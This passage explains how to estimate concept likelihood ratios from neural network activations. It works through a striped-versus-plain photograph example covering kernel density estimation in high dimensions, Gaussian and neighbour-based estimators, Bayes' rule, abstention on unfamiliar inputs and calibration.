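With separate bandwidths, the likelihood ratio tends to favour the smaller group for inputs far from all the examples. Suppose there are 50 striped and 1,000 plain photographs in ten dimensions, with similar spreads. Scott's rule gives bumps of width 0.76 for the striped group and 0.61 for the plain group. An X-ray image that lies 10 units from the nearest example of either kind then gets a likelihood ratio of more than $10^{17}$ in favour of stripes, even though nothing about it is striped, because wider bumps fall away more slowly. With a shared bandwidth, the ratio far from the data depends mainly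 on which group has the nearest example, which is still weak evidence but does not systematically favour the smaller group.

A shared bandwidth also smooths both densities equally, so some of the error cancels when the analyst divides one by the other. A shared bandwidth is the safer default for 200 photographs in each group.

### Why hundreds of dimensions are too many

Fitting the density to all 512 numbers in the average over positions will not work, because each bump would be about as wide as the whole cloud of data. Scott's factor, the width of a bump relative to the spread of the data, is 0.35 in one dimension, 0.68 in ten and 0.99 in 512 when there are 200 examples. More data hardly help, because with 20,000 examples the factor falls to 0.14 in one dimension but only to 0.98 in 512.

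Even with such wide bumps, the estimate also becomes extremely jagged, because distances between points become almost equal relative to their size in high dimensions. Two points drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction are typically about 4.4 apart in ten dimensions and about 32 apart in 512. The spread of these distances is about 1 in both cases. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes pairwise distances as nearly degenerate unless the sample grows exponentially with the dimension, and concludes that kernel estimators and nearest-neighbour methods effectively break down.

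At a distance of 32, a bump of width 0.99 has fallen to about $10^{-227}$ of its peak. An example at a distance of 31 contributes roughly $10^{14}$ times as much as one at 32. The sum over 200 examples therefore reduces to the contribution of the nearest one, and small chance variations in distance change the likelihood by many orders of magnitude.

Statistical theory describes the same problem through error bounds. The lecture slides *Multivariate kernel density estimation* (2025) bound the mean squared error at a point by

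$$C^2 h^{2\beta} + \frac{\text{constant}}{n h^d},$$

where $\beta$ measures how smooth the true density is. The first term is squared bias and favours a small $h$. The second is variance, and it contains $h^d$ because only a fraction of the examples, proportional to the volume of a bump, lie close enough to $z$ to be of use. If $h$ is 0.5, that volume shrinks by a factor of 1,024 between zero and ten dimensions. The best compromise gives an error proportional to $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. For a typical smooth density, with $\beta = 2$, halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many examples in one dimension, 11 times as many in ten, and about $7 \times 10^{38}$ times as many in 512.

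*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that these slow rates are optimal in the worst case, meaning that every estimator converges at least this slowly for some density. But kernel estimators are a particularly poor choice in high dimensions because they converge this slowly for nearly every density, not just the worst ones.

### How many examples are enough

For one simple case the required number can be calculated exactly. Suppose the true density is a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the analyst wants its height at the centre. With $u = 1 + h^2$, the mean squared error relative to the square of the true height is

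$$\left(1-u^{-d/2}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\left[(u^2-1)^{-d/2} - u^{-d}\right].$$

The table gives the smallest sample for which this error falls to 0.1 or below at the best bandwidth. This threshold is lenient, since an error of 0.1 means the estimate is typically off by about 32% of the true height.

| Dimensions | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 67 |
| 4 | 223 |
| 5 | 768 |
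| 6 | 2,790 |
| 8 | 43,700 |
| 10 | 842,000 |

Other criteria give different numbers, but the number of examples needed still grows quickly with dimension. *The curse of dimensionality*, a set of course notes, calculates that matching the error bound of 100 examples in one dimension takes 251 examples in two dimensions, 631 in three, and more than 60,000 in eight. *Evading the curse of dimensionality in nonparametric density estimation* (2015) reports that matching 50 examples in one dimension takes over a million in ten. In *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation* (2021), Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard ran simulations with 100,000 points and found that their kernel method performed poorly above five dimensions unless most of the variables were irrelevant.

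By these standards, 200 photographs are enough to estimate a density accurately in three or four dimensions, but not with the ten components in the specification. Even at the best bandwidth, the estimate at the centre of a ten-dimensional Gaussian would typically be wrong by about 73%.

The likelihood ratio can be useful even when the individual density estimates are badly wrong. Suppose the striped and plain groups are both Gaussian with variance 1 and differ only in their centres. Smoothing increases each variance to $1 + h^2$, which divides the log of the likelihood ratio by $1 + h^2$. With $h = 0.68$ in ten dimensions, each peak drops to about 15% of its true height and a true ratio of 6 becomes 3.4, but the photographs stay in the same order. This example ignores random error, and real activations are less regular. Still, ten components may be enough to rank photographs by how striped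 they look, although the likelihoods themselves would be very inaccurate. An analyst who needs the likelihoods, for example to recognise an X-ray, should use fewer components.

### Reducing the dimension

Every solution to the dimension problem uses an assumption in place of missing data. Keeping only the top principal components, which the preprocessing already does, means assuming that the directions of greatest variation contain the information about stripes. Any information in the other directions is lost.

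A few directions may be enough. *Introduction to Machine Learning* points out that data often look high-dimensional but have a simple structure, because many dimensions contain only noise or because the points lie near a curve or surface. Principal components capture only flat structure, so activations that lie near a curved surface may need many components even if only a few properties vary.

Another way to reduce the dimension is to drop individual neurons. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) fits kernel densities to the activations of one layer, with a separate density for each predicted class. It discards neurons whose variance is below a threshold, on the grounds that they contribute little information. This assumes that the neurons have comparable scales. Bäuerle and colleagues observe that a neuron with outputs between 0 and 1 may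 matter as much to the next layer as one with outputs between 0 and 10. A variance threshold would tend to remove the first neuron even if it were the one that responds to stripes, so the analyst should rescale before filtering. Rescaling every neuron to equal variance would make the threshold unable to distinguish between them, but dividing by each neuron's largest absolute value, as Bäuerle and colleagues do, keeps some differences in variance.

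### A separate density for each neuron

An analyst can keep all 512 neurons by estimating a one-dimensional density for each and multiplying the results:

$$\hat p(z \mid c) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} \hat p_j(z_j \mid c).$$

*Evading the curse of dimensionality in nonparametric density estimation* gives independence between the variables as a case where the rate of convergence does not depend on the number of dimensions. A few hundred examples are plenty to estimate a one-dimensional density of any shape. But small errors add up across neurons. If each neuron's log ratio is off by 0.1 in a random direction, the total over 512 neurons is typically off by 2.3, which changes the likelihood ratio by a factor of almost 10.

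Multiplying the neurons' ratios assumes that the neurons vary independently within each group, which they usually do not. Several neurons may respond to the same edges, and the product then counts the same evidence several times. If one neuron gives a ratio of 1.5 in favour of stripes and 19 others are exact copies of it, the correct combined ratio is still 1.5, but the product is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300.

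For partial correlation there is an exact result in a simple case. Suppose $m$ neurons are jointly Gaussian with variance 1, every pair has correlation $\rho$, and stripes raise the mean of each by the same amount. Then

$$\log(\text{product ratio}) = \bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)\,\log(\text{true ratio}).$$

With 20 neurons and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier on the log ratio is 6.7, so a true ratio of 2 becomes about 100. With 512 neurons, even a weak correlation of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 52, and the same ratio becomes about $5 \times 10^{15}$.

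The photographs keep their order in this example because the same multiplier applies to all of them. In a real layer, large groups of similar neurons outweigh a single neuron with independent information, which changes the order. For example, if 100 neurons respond to grass and three to stripes, a plain horse on grassland may score higher than a striped deckchair.

Applying the product to principal components instead of neurons removes part of the problem, because the components are uncorrelated over the two groups together. They can still be correlated within each group, and uncorrelated variables can depend on each other in ways that correlation does not measure.

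### Gaussians and mixtures

A single Gaussian is much easier to estimate than a kernel density because its shape is fixed in advance. The analyst calculates the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of each group and uses

$$\hat p(z \mid c) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}|\Sigma_c|^{1/2}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\right).$$

This is the same function as one bump in the kernel estimate, stretched to cover the whole group. Its covariance matrix accounts for correlations. In ten dimensions there are 65 numbers to estimate, 10 for the mean and 55 for the covariance, and 200 examples are enough. In 512 dimensions there are 131,840, and a covariance matrix estimated from 200 examples has no inverse, so the formula cannot be used.

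Simplifying the covariance matrix makes it usable again. A diagonal matrix keeps only the variances, which reduces the count to 1,024 numbers but brings back the assumption of independence and the resulting overconfidence. Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one, such as its own diagonal, in proportions chosen by cross-validation. Using the same covariance matrix for both groups also reduces the number of parameters, and makes the boundary between them flat, like that of a linear probe.

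A Gaussian can fit activations poorly because it has only one peak and elliptical contours. If zebras and fabrics formed separate clusters, the fitted density would be highest in the gap between them. Many networks also set negative outputs to zero, so some neurons have many activations that are exactly zero and a long tail to the right. Averaging over positions smooths these distributions but does not necessarily make them symmetrical.

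A Gaussian mixture adds several weighted Gaussians together:

$$\hat p(z \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathcal N(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

A Gaussian mixture with $K=1$ is the single Gaussian. With one component centred on each example, equal weights and a shared covariance matrix, it is the kernel estimate. Three components could represent striped animals, fabrics and road markings separately. In ten dimensions, three components with full covariance matrices have 197 free parameters, nearly as many as there are striped photographs, so diagonal matrices, with 62 parameters in total, are more realistic. The fitting algorithm improves an initial guess step by step, and its result can depend on that guess. It can also shrink a component onto a single photograph, which drives the likelihood to infinity, unless the analyst sets a minimum variance.

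### Distances to neighbours

The analyst can also fix the number of neighbours instead of the width of the bumps. Let $r_1$ be the distance from the new vector to its $k$-th nearest striped example and $r_0$ the distance to its $k$-th nearest plain one. A short distance means a crowded neighbourhood, and the estimated density is $k$ divided by $n$ times the volume of a ball with that radius. In the ratio most of this cancels:

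$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = \frac{n_0}{n_1}\left(\frac{r_0}{r_1}\right)^{d}.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of striped and plain examples. The estimate adapts to crowded and sparse regions without a bandwidth. If the groups are equally large, a deckchair whose plain neighbours are 20% farther away than its striped ones gets a ratio of about 6 in ten dimensions. In 512 dimensions, a difference of only 1% gives a ratio of 163, so the exponent makes the result look certain even when the difference is noise.

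Many analysts therefore use the distances directly and don't interpret the score as a probability. Kim and colleagues, for example, take the distance from a new activation to the nearest training activation of the same predicted class, then divide it by the distance from that neighbour to the nearest activation of any other class. For stripes, the two classes would be the striped and plain photographs. A low value means that the deckchair is close to a striped example that is far from the plain ones. The method still assumes that distance reflects similarity, so it depends on how the neurons are scaled. The analyst also has to store every example.

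### Distributions over concept directions

Some recent work on language models also represents a concept by a distribution, but not always a distribution of activations. *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2024) proposes a Gaussian concept subspace for each concept, out of concern that the direction found by a linear probe depends heavily on its training examples.

For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", GPT-4o wrote 5,000 texts with the concept and 5,000 without it. A linear probe was trained on the last token's activations for 1,000 texts of each kind, in three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Repeating this 1,000 times with newly drawn texts gave 1,000 weight vectors per concept, to which a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix was fitted. Vectors sampled from near the mean of this Gaussian were then used to steer the models, for instance towards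 more joyful film reviews.

The Gaussian here describes where a probe's direction is likely to fall, and an activation has no meaningful likelihood under it. It is wide largely because each probe saw a different sample, so it should narrow as the samples grow. The distribution of striped activations, by contrast, stays wide however many photographs the analyst collects, because striped things such as zebras and deckchairs differ.

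### A density model trained on a billion activations

In February 2026, Luo, Feng and colleagues published a far larger model of activations in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained diffusion models on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama language model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, so it can start from pure noise and produce new examples, here artificial activations, in many small steps. The researchers trained four versions on 2,048-dimensional activations from one language model and a fifth on 4,096-dimensional activations from another.

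Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance, which is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance. For the smaller language model, the best version of their generative model scored 0.53. Two samples of real activations differed by 0.22, and activations that a sparse autoencoder had reconstructed from real ones scored 1.99. For the larger language model, the distance was 5.93, against 2.60 for real samples and 6.91 for the autoencoder. These results are good for a space where kernel estimation does not work, and they suggest that activations have a structure that a neural network can learn. However, the distance depends only on means and covariances, so it is little evidence that the generative model would give any particular activation the right density.

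The model was trained on activations from general web text without concept labels, so it corresponds to $p(a)$, not $p(a \mid c=1)$. An analyst therefore cannot use it to determine whether a sentence is polite. Luo and colleagues use it mainly to repair activations that steering has pushed into unnatural regions, by adding noise and then using the model to remove it.

An unlabelled density could still support concept detection. Bayes' rule gives

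$$p(a \mid c=1) = \frac{P(c=1 \mid a)\,p(a)}{P(c=1)},$$

so a well-calibrated probe for politeness, together with a good model of $p(a)$, would define a concept distribution without a separate density fit to the polite examples. The density model would also flag unfamiliar activations, which a probe alone cannot do. Neither step is routine. A diffusion model does not output a density directly, and calculating one requires following an activation through the whole denoising process. The cost of training is also on a different scale from that of fitting 200 bumps. The longest run took 5.6 days on one A100 graphics processor, and each halving of the gap between the training loss and its estimated minimum took about 60 times more computation.

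### Choosing an estimator

With 200 photographs in each group, an analyst can fit several of the smaller models and compare their average log likelihood on photographs held back for choosing settings. The comparison is fair only if all the models use the same transformed vectors. The sample sizes below are rough guides, except those from the calculation above or from Luo and colleagues.

| Estimator | Examples needed per group | Shapes allowed | Main cost |
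|---|---|---|---|
| KDE on 3–4 components | 67–223 for moderate accuracy | Any smooth shape | Discards most of the layer |
| KDE on 10 components | 842,000 for the same accuracy; a few hundred may be enough for ranking | Any smooth shape, heavily blurred | Likelihood values are unreliable |
| One-dimensional KDE per neuron, multiplied | A few hundred, for any number of neurons | Any shape for each neuron, with no dependence between them | Overconfident when neurons are correlated |
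| Gaussian, full covariance | Several times the number of dimensions | One ellipse | Needs shrinkage in high dimensions |
| Gaussian, diagonal covariance | Tens to hundreds | One ellipse aligned with the axes | Overconfident when neurons are correlated |
| Gaussian mixture | Roughly that of one Gaussian for each component | Several ellipses | Unstable fitting; number of components to choose |
| Nearest neighbours | Grows with dimension as for KDE | Any shape | Stores all examples; extreme ratios in high dimensions |
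| Diffusion model | One billion unlabelled activations in total | Very flexible | Days of training; describes all activations instead of one concept |

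## Scoring a new input and deciding whether the concept is present

Once the analyst has both densities, scoring a new photograph takes little computation, and a small example in one dimension makes each step easy to check. Suppose that four striped photographs have values of 2.0, 2.4, 3.0 and 3.1 on the first principal component, and four plain ones have values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6. The bandwidth is 0.5 for both groups. A new photograph shows a corduroy jacket, whose ribs might pass for stripes, and its value is 1.8. The two likelihoods are

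$$L_1 = \frac{0.923+0.487+0.056+0.034}{4 \times 0.5\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.299, \qquad L_0 = \frac{0.006+0.034+0.198+0.923}{4 \times 0.5\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.232,$$

where each number in a numerator is the height of one example's bump at 1.8, relative to its peak. The likelihood ratio is 1.29.

### Why the concept likelihood alone misleads

Suppose a second photograph, of a zebra crossing, has a value of 3.6. Its likelihood is 0.230 under the concept distribution but only 0.00007 under the background distribution, because 3.6 is far from all the plain examples. The ratio is about 3,400. The jacket has a higher likelihood under the concept distribution because it lies near the striped examples, but it lies almost as near the plain ones. An analyst who used only the concept likelihood would therefore wrongly conclude that the jacket is more striped than the zebra crossing.

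This problem is worse in a real layer, because most of what makes an activation typical is common to all concepts. A well-lit photograph of a single object in the middle of the frame is likely to produce an activation with fairly high density under "striped", "wooden" and "red".

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a density model on small pictures of clothes, rather than on activations, and tested whether its likelihood could tell clothes from handwritten digits. They measured this by the AUROC, the probability that a random picture of clothes scores higher than a random digit, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.091, so the digit had the higher likelihood about 91% of the time, even though the model was trained on clothes. The likelihood depended mostly on how many pixels were black, and the digits have more black background.

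Their remedy was to divide by the likelihood under a second model, trained on randomly altered copies of the same pictures. If an input consists of a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$ that are independent, each likelihood is a product of two factors, and

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = \log\frac{p(x_B)}{p_0(x_B)} + \log\frac{p(x_S)}{p_0(x_S)}.$$

The first term vanishes if both models describe the background equally well. The AUROC rose to 0.996. On bacterial DNA, where the confounding factor was the share of two of the four bases, the AUROC rose less, from 0.626 to 0.755.

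The condition on the first term is hard to meet, as *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out. For stripes, it means that the two groups of photographs need similar lighting and scenery, which is another reason to use matched negatives. *Resultant* (2024) adds that dividing by a background model widens the average gap between the two kinds of input only if the background model gives a higher average log likelihood to the inputs that should score low. This may well fail when the background model is fitted to artificially altered inputs. It is less likely to fail here, because the analyst fits the background distribution to plain photographs, which will normally get a higher likelihood under it than striped ones do.

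### Units and coordinates

The ratio also removes the dependence on units that makes raw densities hard to compare. If $z' = Az + b$ is an invertible linear change of coordinates, such as a rescaling or a rotation, the new densities satisfy

$$\log p'(z' \mid c) = \log p(z \mid c) - \log|\det A|$$

for both groups, and the last term cancels.

For kernel estimates, this holds only if the analyst also transforms the bumps by replacing the bandwidth matrix $H$ with $AHA^{\top}$, which keeps distances measured in bandwidths the same. Multiplying every value in the example by 10 and using a bandwidth of 5 gives likelihoods of 0.0299 and 0.0232, whose ratio is still 1.29. If the bandwidth stays at 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.00, because only the nearest example in each group still matters and those two examples are equally far from the jacket.

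Nonlinear transformations also leave the ratio of the true densities unchanged, but they change the kernel estimates because a Gaussian kernel does not stay Gaussian. For example, taking logarithms of all nine values and using a bandwidth of 0.28, which corresponds to 0.5 in the original units near the jacket, raises the estimated ratio from 1.29 to 1.93. The estimated ratio therefore still depends on an assumed choice of coordinates.

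The dependence is much worse with single densities. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that an invertible transformation can give the points almost any densities, including ones that completely reverse their order. Knowing the true density exactly does not solve this problem.

### From the ratio to a probability

Bayes' rule is easiest to use in terms of log odds:

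$$\log\frac{P(c=1 \mid a^*)}{P(c=0 \mid a^*)} = \log\frac{L_1}{L_0} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the activation, and the second is the prior, which depends only on how common the concept is. For the jacket, the first term, the log likelihood ratio, is 0.256. If half of all photographs are striped, the second term is zero and the probability of stripes is 0.56. If one in ten is striped, the second term is −2.197 and the probability is 0.13.

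Forensic scientists divide the work in the same way. In *Gaussian Mixture Models of Between-Source Variation for Likelihood Ratio Computation*, the expert reports only the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds. This makes sense for concept detection too, because someone applying the detector to fashion photographs needs a different prior from someone applying it to landscapes.

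The jacket's ratio is sensitive to the choice of bandwidth and examples. It is 1.02 at a bandwidth of 0.2 and 1.16 at a bandwidth of 1. Removing the striped example at 2.0 lowers it to 0.66, and removing the plain one at 1.6 instead raises it to 4.7. With so few examples, we can reasonably conclude only that the activation provides hardly any evidence either way.

### Several concepts at once

A deckchair can be striped, wooden and outdoors at once, so each concept keeps the separate yes-or-no variable that Barbiero and colleagues give it. Each concept also needs its own background distribution. The background for "striped", for example, describes photographs without stripes, including those that show wood, so it cannot also be the background for "wooden".

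The resulting probabilities need not add up to one. A deckchair might get 0.9 for "striped" and 0.8 for "wooden". Dividing each concept's likelihood by the sum over all concepts would be a mistake, because strong evidence for wood would then lower the score for stripes. That calculation is appropriate only when exactly one of the options can be true, as when identifying the digit in a picture of a single numeral.

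The separate probabilities of two concepts don't determine how likely they are to occur together. If an object has a 0.9 probability of being striped and a 0.8 probability of being wooden, the probability that it is both could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. It would be 0.72 if the two concepts were independent given the activation. Testing many concepts also produces false alarms. If 100 concepts are absent and the detector has a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it would report about five of them as present.

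### Choosing a threshold

Some uses require a yes or a no. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of overlooking stripes and $C_{\text{fa}}$ the cost of a false alarm. If $P$ is the probability of stripes, reporting them costs $(1-P)\,C_{\text{fa}}$ on average and not reporting them costs $P\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Reporting is cheaper when

$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} > \frac{C_{\text{fa}}}{C_{\text{miss}}} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

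In the example, every striped value is higher than every plain one, so the ratio increases steadily with the activation. Each threshold on the ratio therefore corresponds to a single cut-off on the component.

| Share of striped photographs | Costs | Ratio needed | Cut-off | Jacket at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Equal | 1 | 1.72 | Striped |
| 0.5 | False alarm 10 times worse | 10 | 2.43 | Not striped |
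| 0.1 | Equal | 9 | 2.40 | Not striped |
| 0.1 | Miss 10 times worse | 0.9 | 1.68 | Striped |

In the last row, the analyst reports stripes even though their probability is only 0.13. This would make sense for a first pass over a large collection, where a person checks every detection.

Another option is to pick the threshold that works best on labelled data. *Feature selection with a genetic algorithm can help improve the distinguishing power* does this with a ratio of two kernel densities that indicates whether two microbiome samples come from one person or from identical twins. One of its thresholds maximises the Youden index, which is the share of positives detected plus the share of negatives correctly rejected, minus one. With exact densities, the index is highest at a ratio of 1, so using it amounts to assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad and both groups equally common.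 A threshold fitted this way can correct for systematic errors in the densities, but it still relies on the assumption that both kinds of error are equally bad.

### When both likelihoods are almost zero

Suppose someone feeds the network an X-ray image whose value on the component is 8, far from any example of either kind. The likelihoods are about $3 \times 10^{-22}$ under the concept distribution and $5 \times 10^{-37}$ under the background distribution, a ratio of about $6 \times 10^{14}$. Even if only one photograph in ten is striped, Bayes' rule gives a probability of stripes of almost exactly 1.

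This far out, only the nearest example of each group contributes, at 3.1 and 1.6. With each unit of distance, the log ratio grows by $(3.1-1.6)/h^2 = 6$, so the ratio grows about 400-fold. The result therefore depends on the shape of the Gaussian tails, which the analyst chose for convenience, without data to support it.

The same thing happened in a forensic application. Guo, Li and Tang (2026), in *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification*, fitted one kernel density to a detector's scores for real faces and another to its scores for fake ones. The scores clustered near 0.4 and 0.6. Most likelihood ratios were between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{3}$, but a few were as high as $10^{10}$. Guo and colleagues traced these to regions with almost no data and limited the ratio to between about 1/231 and 98.

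Such limits come from a stress test. The analyst adds one badly misleading case to each group, then finds the range of ratios over which the system still does better than one that always answers 1. In the simplest case there are $n$ examples per group and the ratio separates them perfectly. After the addition, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both $1/(n+1)$. Suppose the groups are equally common and a false alarm costs $T$ times as much as a miss, so that the analyst reports stripes only for ratios above $T$. The system beats the constant answer if

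$$\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{T}{n+1} < 1, \qquad\text{that is, if}\quad T < n.$$

A ratio above 4 is therefore unjustified with four examples per group, as is a ratio above 200 with 200 examples. *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* tests these bounds and two other ways of shrinking ratios towards one, because small samples can make evidence look stronger than it is.

*acmgscaler* (Badonyi and Marsh, 2025), a software package for judging whether genetic variants cause disease, also compares two kernel densities. It moves any score outside the range of the labelled examples to the nearest end of that range. For the X-ray, this would replace 8 with 3.1 and reduce the ratio to 219.

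Both remedies make the ratio less extreme, but a ratio of 4 or 219 still wrongly counts as evidence that the X-ray is striped. Moving an outlying score to the end of the range is reasonable for a single score where a higher value always indicates a more harmful variant. But an activation can be extreme for reasons unrelated to stripes, and then the detector should give no answer.

### A rule for abstaining

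The calculation goes wrong because it allows only two explanations, striped or plain, and an X-ray fits neither. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of inputs comes from some other source with density $u(a)$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the new input is one of these:

$$P(\text{other} \mid a^*) = \frac{\rho\, u(a^*)}{\rho\, u(a^*) + (1-\rho)\,[\pi L_1 + (1-\pi) L_0]}.$$

Nobody knows what the other inputs look like, so the simplest choice is to make $u$ constant over a wide range. The probability that an input is something else is then high exactly when the expression in square brackets is low, which requires both likelihoods to be low unless one group is extremely rare. For example, suppose $\rho$ is 1%, $u$ is 0.01 over a range 100 units wide, and half of the remaining photographs are striped. The probability of being something else is then 0.0004 for the jacket and practically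 1 for the X-ray.

A slightly simpler rule does not depend on the prior:

$$\text{abstain if } \max(L_1, L_0) < \tau.$$

Using the larger likelihood ensures that the detector still answers for a clearly striped photograph in a collection where stripes are very rare.

The flat density $u$ is a substantive assumption, because a density that is uniform in one set of coordinates is usually not uniform in another. Le Lan and Dinh report Bishop's interpretation of a density cut-off as a ratio with a uniform background. They also describe a picture in which almost all the pixels are near-black and a few are white. A person would pick out the white pixels as unusual, but a density cut-off would not, because their colours are nearly identical and so form a small but dense cluster. Similarly, a few near-identical barcodes in the plain group would make any similar barcode look familiar.

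In high dimensions, most of the data can lie far from the point of highest density. In a ten-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the density is highest at the centre, but only about one example in 5,800 lies within one unit of it. A blank image whose activation is close to average on every component could therefore have a higher likelihood than any real photograph. Le Lan and Dinh describe a remedy called a typicality test, which accepts inputs whose log density is close to its average value instead of those with a high density. For a concept detector, an upper limit on the likelihood in addition to $\tau$ would have much the same effect. But typicality tests also depend on the choice of coordinates.

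### Setting the limit on held-out data

The analyst can set $\tau$ using the photographs held back for choosing settings (50 striped and 50 plain in the specification for "striped"). The analyst computes $\max(L_1, L_0)$ for each photograph and sets $\tau$ at the fifth lowest of the 100 values, which makes the detector abstain on about 5% of ordinary photographs. But with only 100 photographs, the true rate could easily be anything from 2% to 10%.

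The photographs used to fit the densities are unsuitable for this, because their own bumps inflate their likelihoods. When data are scarce, leaving out one example at a time solves the problem, as it does in choosing a bandwidth. *Performance Evaluation of Source Camera Attribution by Using Likelihood Ratio Methods* computes its likelihood ratios in this way. For the eight examples here, the results are:

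| Example left out | $L_1$ | $L_0$ | Larger of the two | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, 2.0 | 0.253 | 0.165 | 0.253 | 1.5 |
| Striped, 2.4 | 0.422 | 0.058 | 0.422 | 7.3 |
| Striped, 3.0 | 0.426 | 0.004 | 0.426 | 107 |
| Striped, 3.1 | 0.384 | 0.002 | 0.384 | 172 |
| Plain, 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.327 | 0.327 | 0.001 |
| Plain, 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.439 | 0.439 | 0.005 |
| Plain, 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.05 |
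| Plain, 1.6 | 0.206 | 0.129 | 0.206 | 1.6 |

Eight values are too few to estimate a percentile, so $\tau$ can be set to the lowest, 0.206. The detector then gives an answer only for activations between about −0.26 and 3.65. The jacket (0.299) and the zebra crossing (0.230) pass, while the X-ray's value is more than 20 orders of magnitude below $\tau$.

With a single limit, the detector abstains too often on the more varied group, whose examples are spread out and so have lower densities. The analyst can avoid this by setting separate limits, $\tau_1$ from the values of $L_1$ for held-out striped photographs and $\tau_0$ from the values of $L_0$ for held-out plain ones. The detector then abstains only if $L_1 < \tau_1$ and $L_0 < \tau_0$. If each limit is the true 5th percentile for its group, the detector abstains on at most 5% of either group. Changing the layer, the preprocessing or the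 bandwidth changes the densities, so the analyst then has to set the limits again. How reliably low likelihoods identify unfamiliar inputs in real networks is an empirical question.

### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 80% of the photographs to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be striped. Likelihood ratios are calibrated if, for example, a ratio of 6 occurs six times as often among striped photographs as among plain ones. Exact densities would give calibrated ratios, but estimated densities rarely do. Smoothing pulls the ratios towards 1, and multiplying the ratios of correlated neurons pushes them away from 1.

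A common measure of the damage is the log likelihood ratio cost, which researchers first used for speaker verification, according to *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*. With $n_1$ striped and $n_0$ plain test photographs and a ratio $r$ for each, it is

$$C_{\text{llr}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{striped}} \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{r_i}\right) + \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{plain}} \log_2(1+r_j)\right].$$

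A perfect detector scores 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1. The eight ratios in the table give 0.30. Confident errors raise the score sharply. If the test also included a plain photograph with an activation of 8, the score would rise to 5.2, far worse than having no detector.

To improve calibration, the analyst can fit a correction to held-out ratios. One method is isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the labels. It sorts the examples by ratio, gives each striped one a 1 and each plain one a 0, and replaces neighbours that are in the wrong order with their average. The eight sorted examples have the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The fourth and fifth are in the wrong order, so both become 0.5, and their corrected ratio is 1. The other six keep probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which correspond to ratios of zero and infinity. With so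 few examples, isotonic regression makes the extreme ratios more overconfident.

Logistic regression on the log ratio is safer for small samples. It replaces $\log r$ with $\alpha + \beta \log r$ and fits only two numbers. A value of $\beta$ below 1 shrinks every log ratio. If striped photographs don't make up half of the held-out set, the analyst has to subtract the log odds of a striped photograph in that set from $\alpha$, or the base rate will count twice.

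Guo and colleagues report that calibration with isotonic regression reduced the cost from 0.29 to 0.16. But they describe 0.16 as the theoretical minimum for those test scores, so a correction fitted beforehand on other data would probably not reach it. The calibration did not carry over to other collections of face photographs, where the system also lost much of its ability to separate the two groups. Its AUROC there was 0.62 to 0.78, against 0.98 for the underlying detector on data from the original collection.

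The fitted correction does not show how uncertain an individual ratio is. Badonyi and Marsh estimate this by resampling the labelled variants with replacement 1,000 times and fitting both densities each time. They then use isotonic regression to make the ratios increase with the score, and report the median. For ratios above 1, they base the classification on the lower end of a confidence interval, which is a good precaution. However, their interval is for the median over the resamples, so adding resamples narrows it even without more labelled variants. An analyst with few photographs should instead report the range that contains, say, 95% of the resampled ratios.

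### Computing with logarithms

Likelihoods far from the data can be too small for a computer to store. In double precision, a one-dimensional Gaussian bump rounds to zero at about 39 bandwidths from its centre. In the example, an activation of 25 would make both likelihoods zero and their ratio undefined. In ten dimensions, a moderate distance on each component can have the same effect.

The solution is to work with logarithms throughout. Let $e_i = -\lVert z - z_i \rVert^2/(2h^2)$ be the exponent for example $i$, and let $e_{\max}$ be the largest of them. Then

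$$\log \hat p(z) = e_{\max} + \log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(e_i - e_{\max}) - \log n - d\log h - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The largest term in the sum is now exactly 1, so the sum cannot round to zero. This is the log-sum-exp method, and most numerical libraries include it. For the X-ray, the striped examples have exponents of −72, −62.72, −50 and −48.02. The sum is 1.138, and the log likelihood is −49.50. The plain examples give a log likelihood of −83.53. The difference, 34.03, is the log of $6 \times 10^{14}$.

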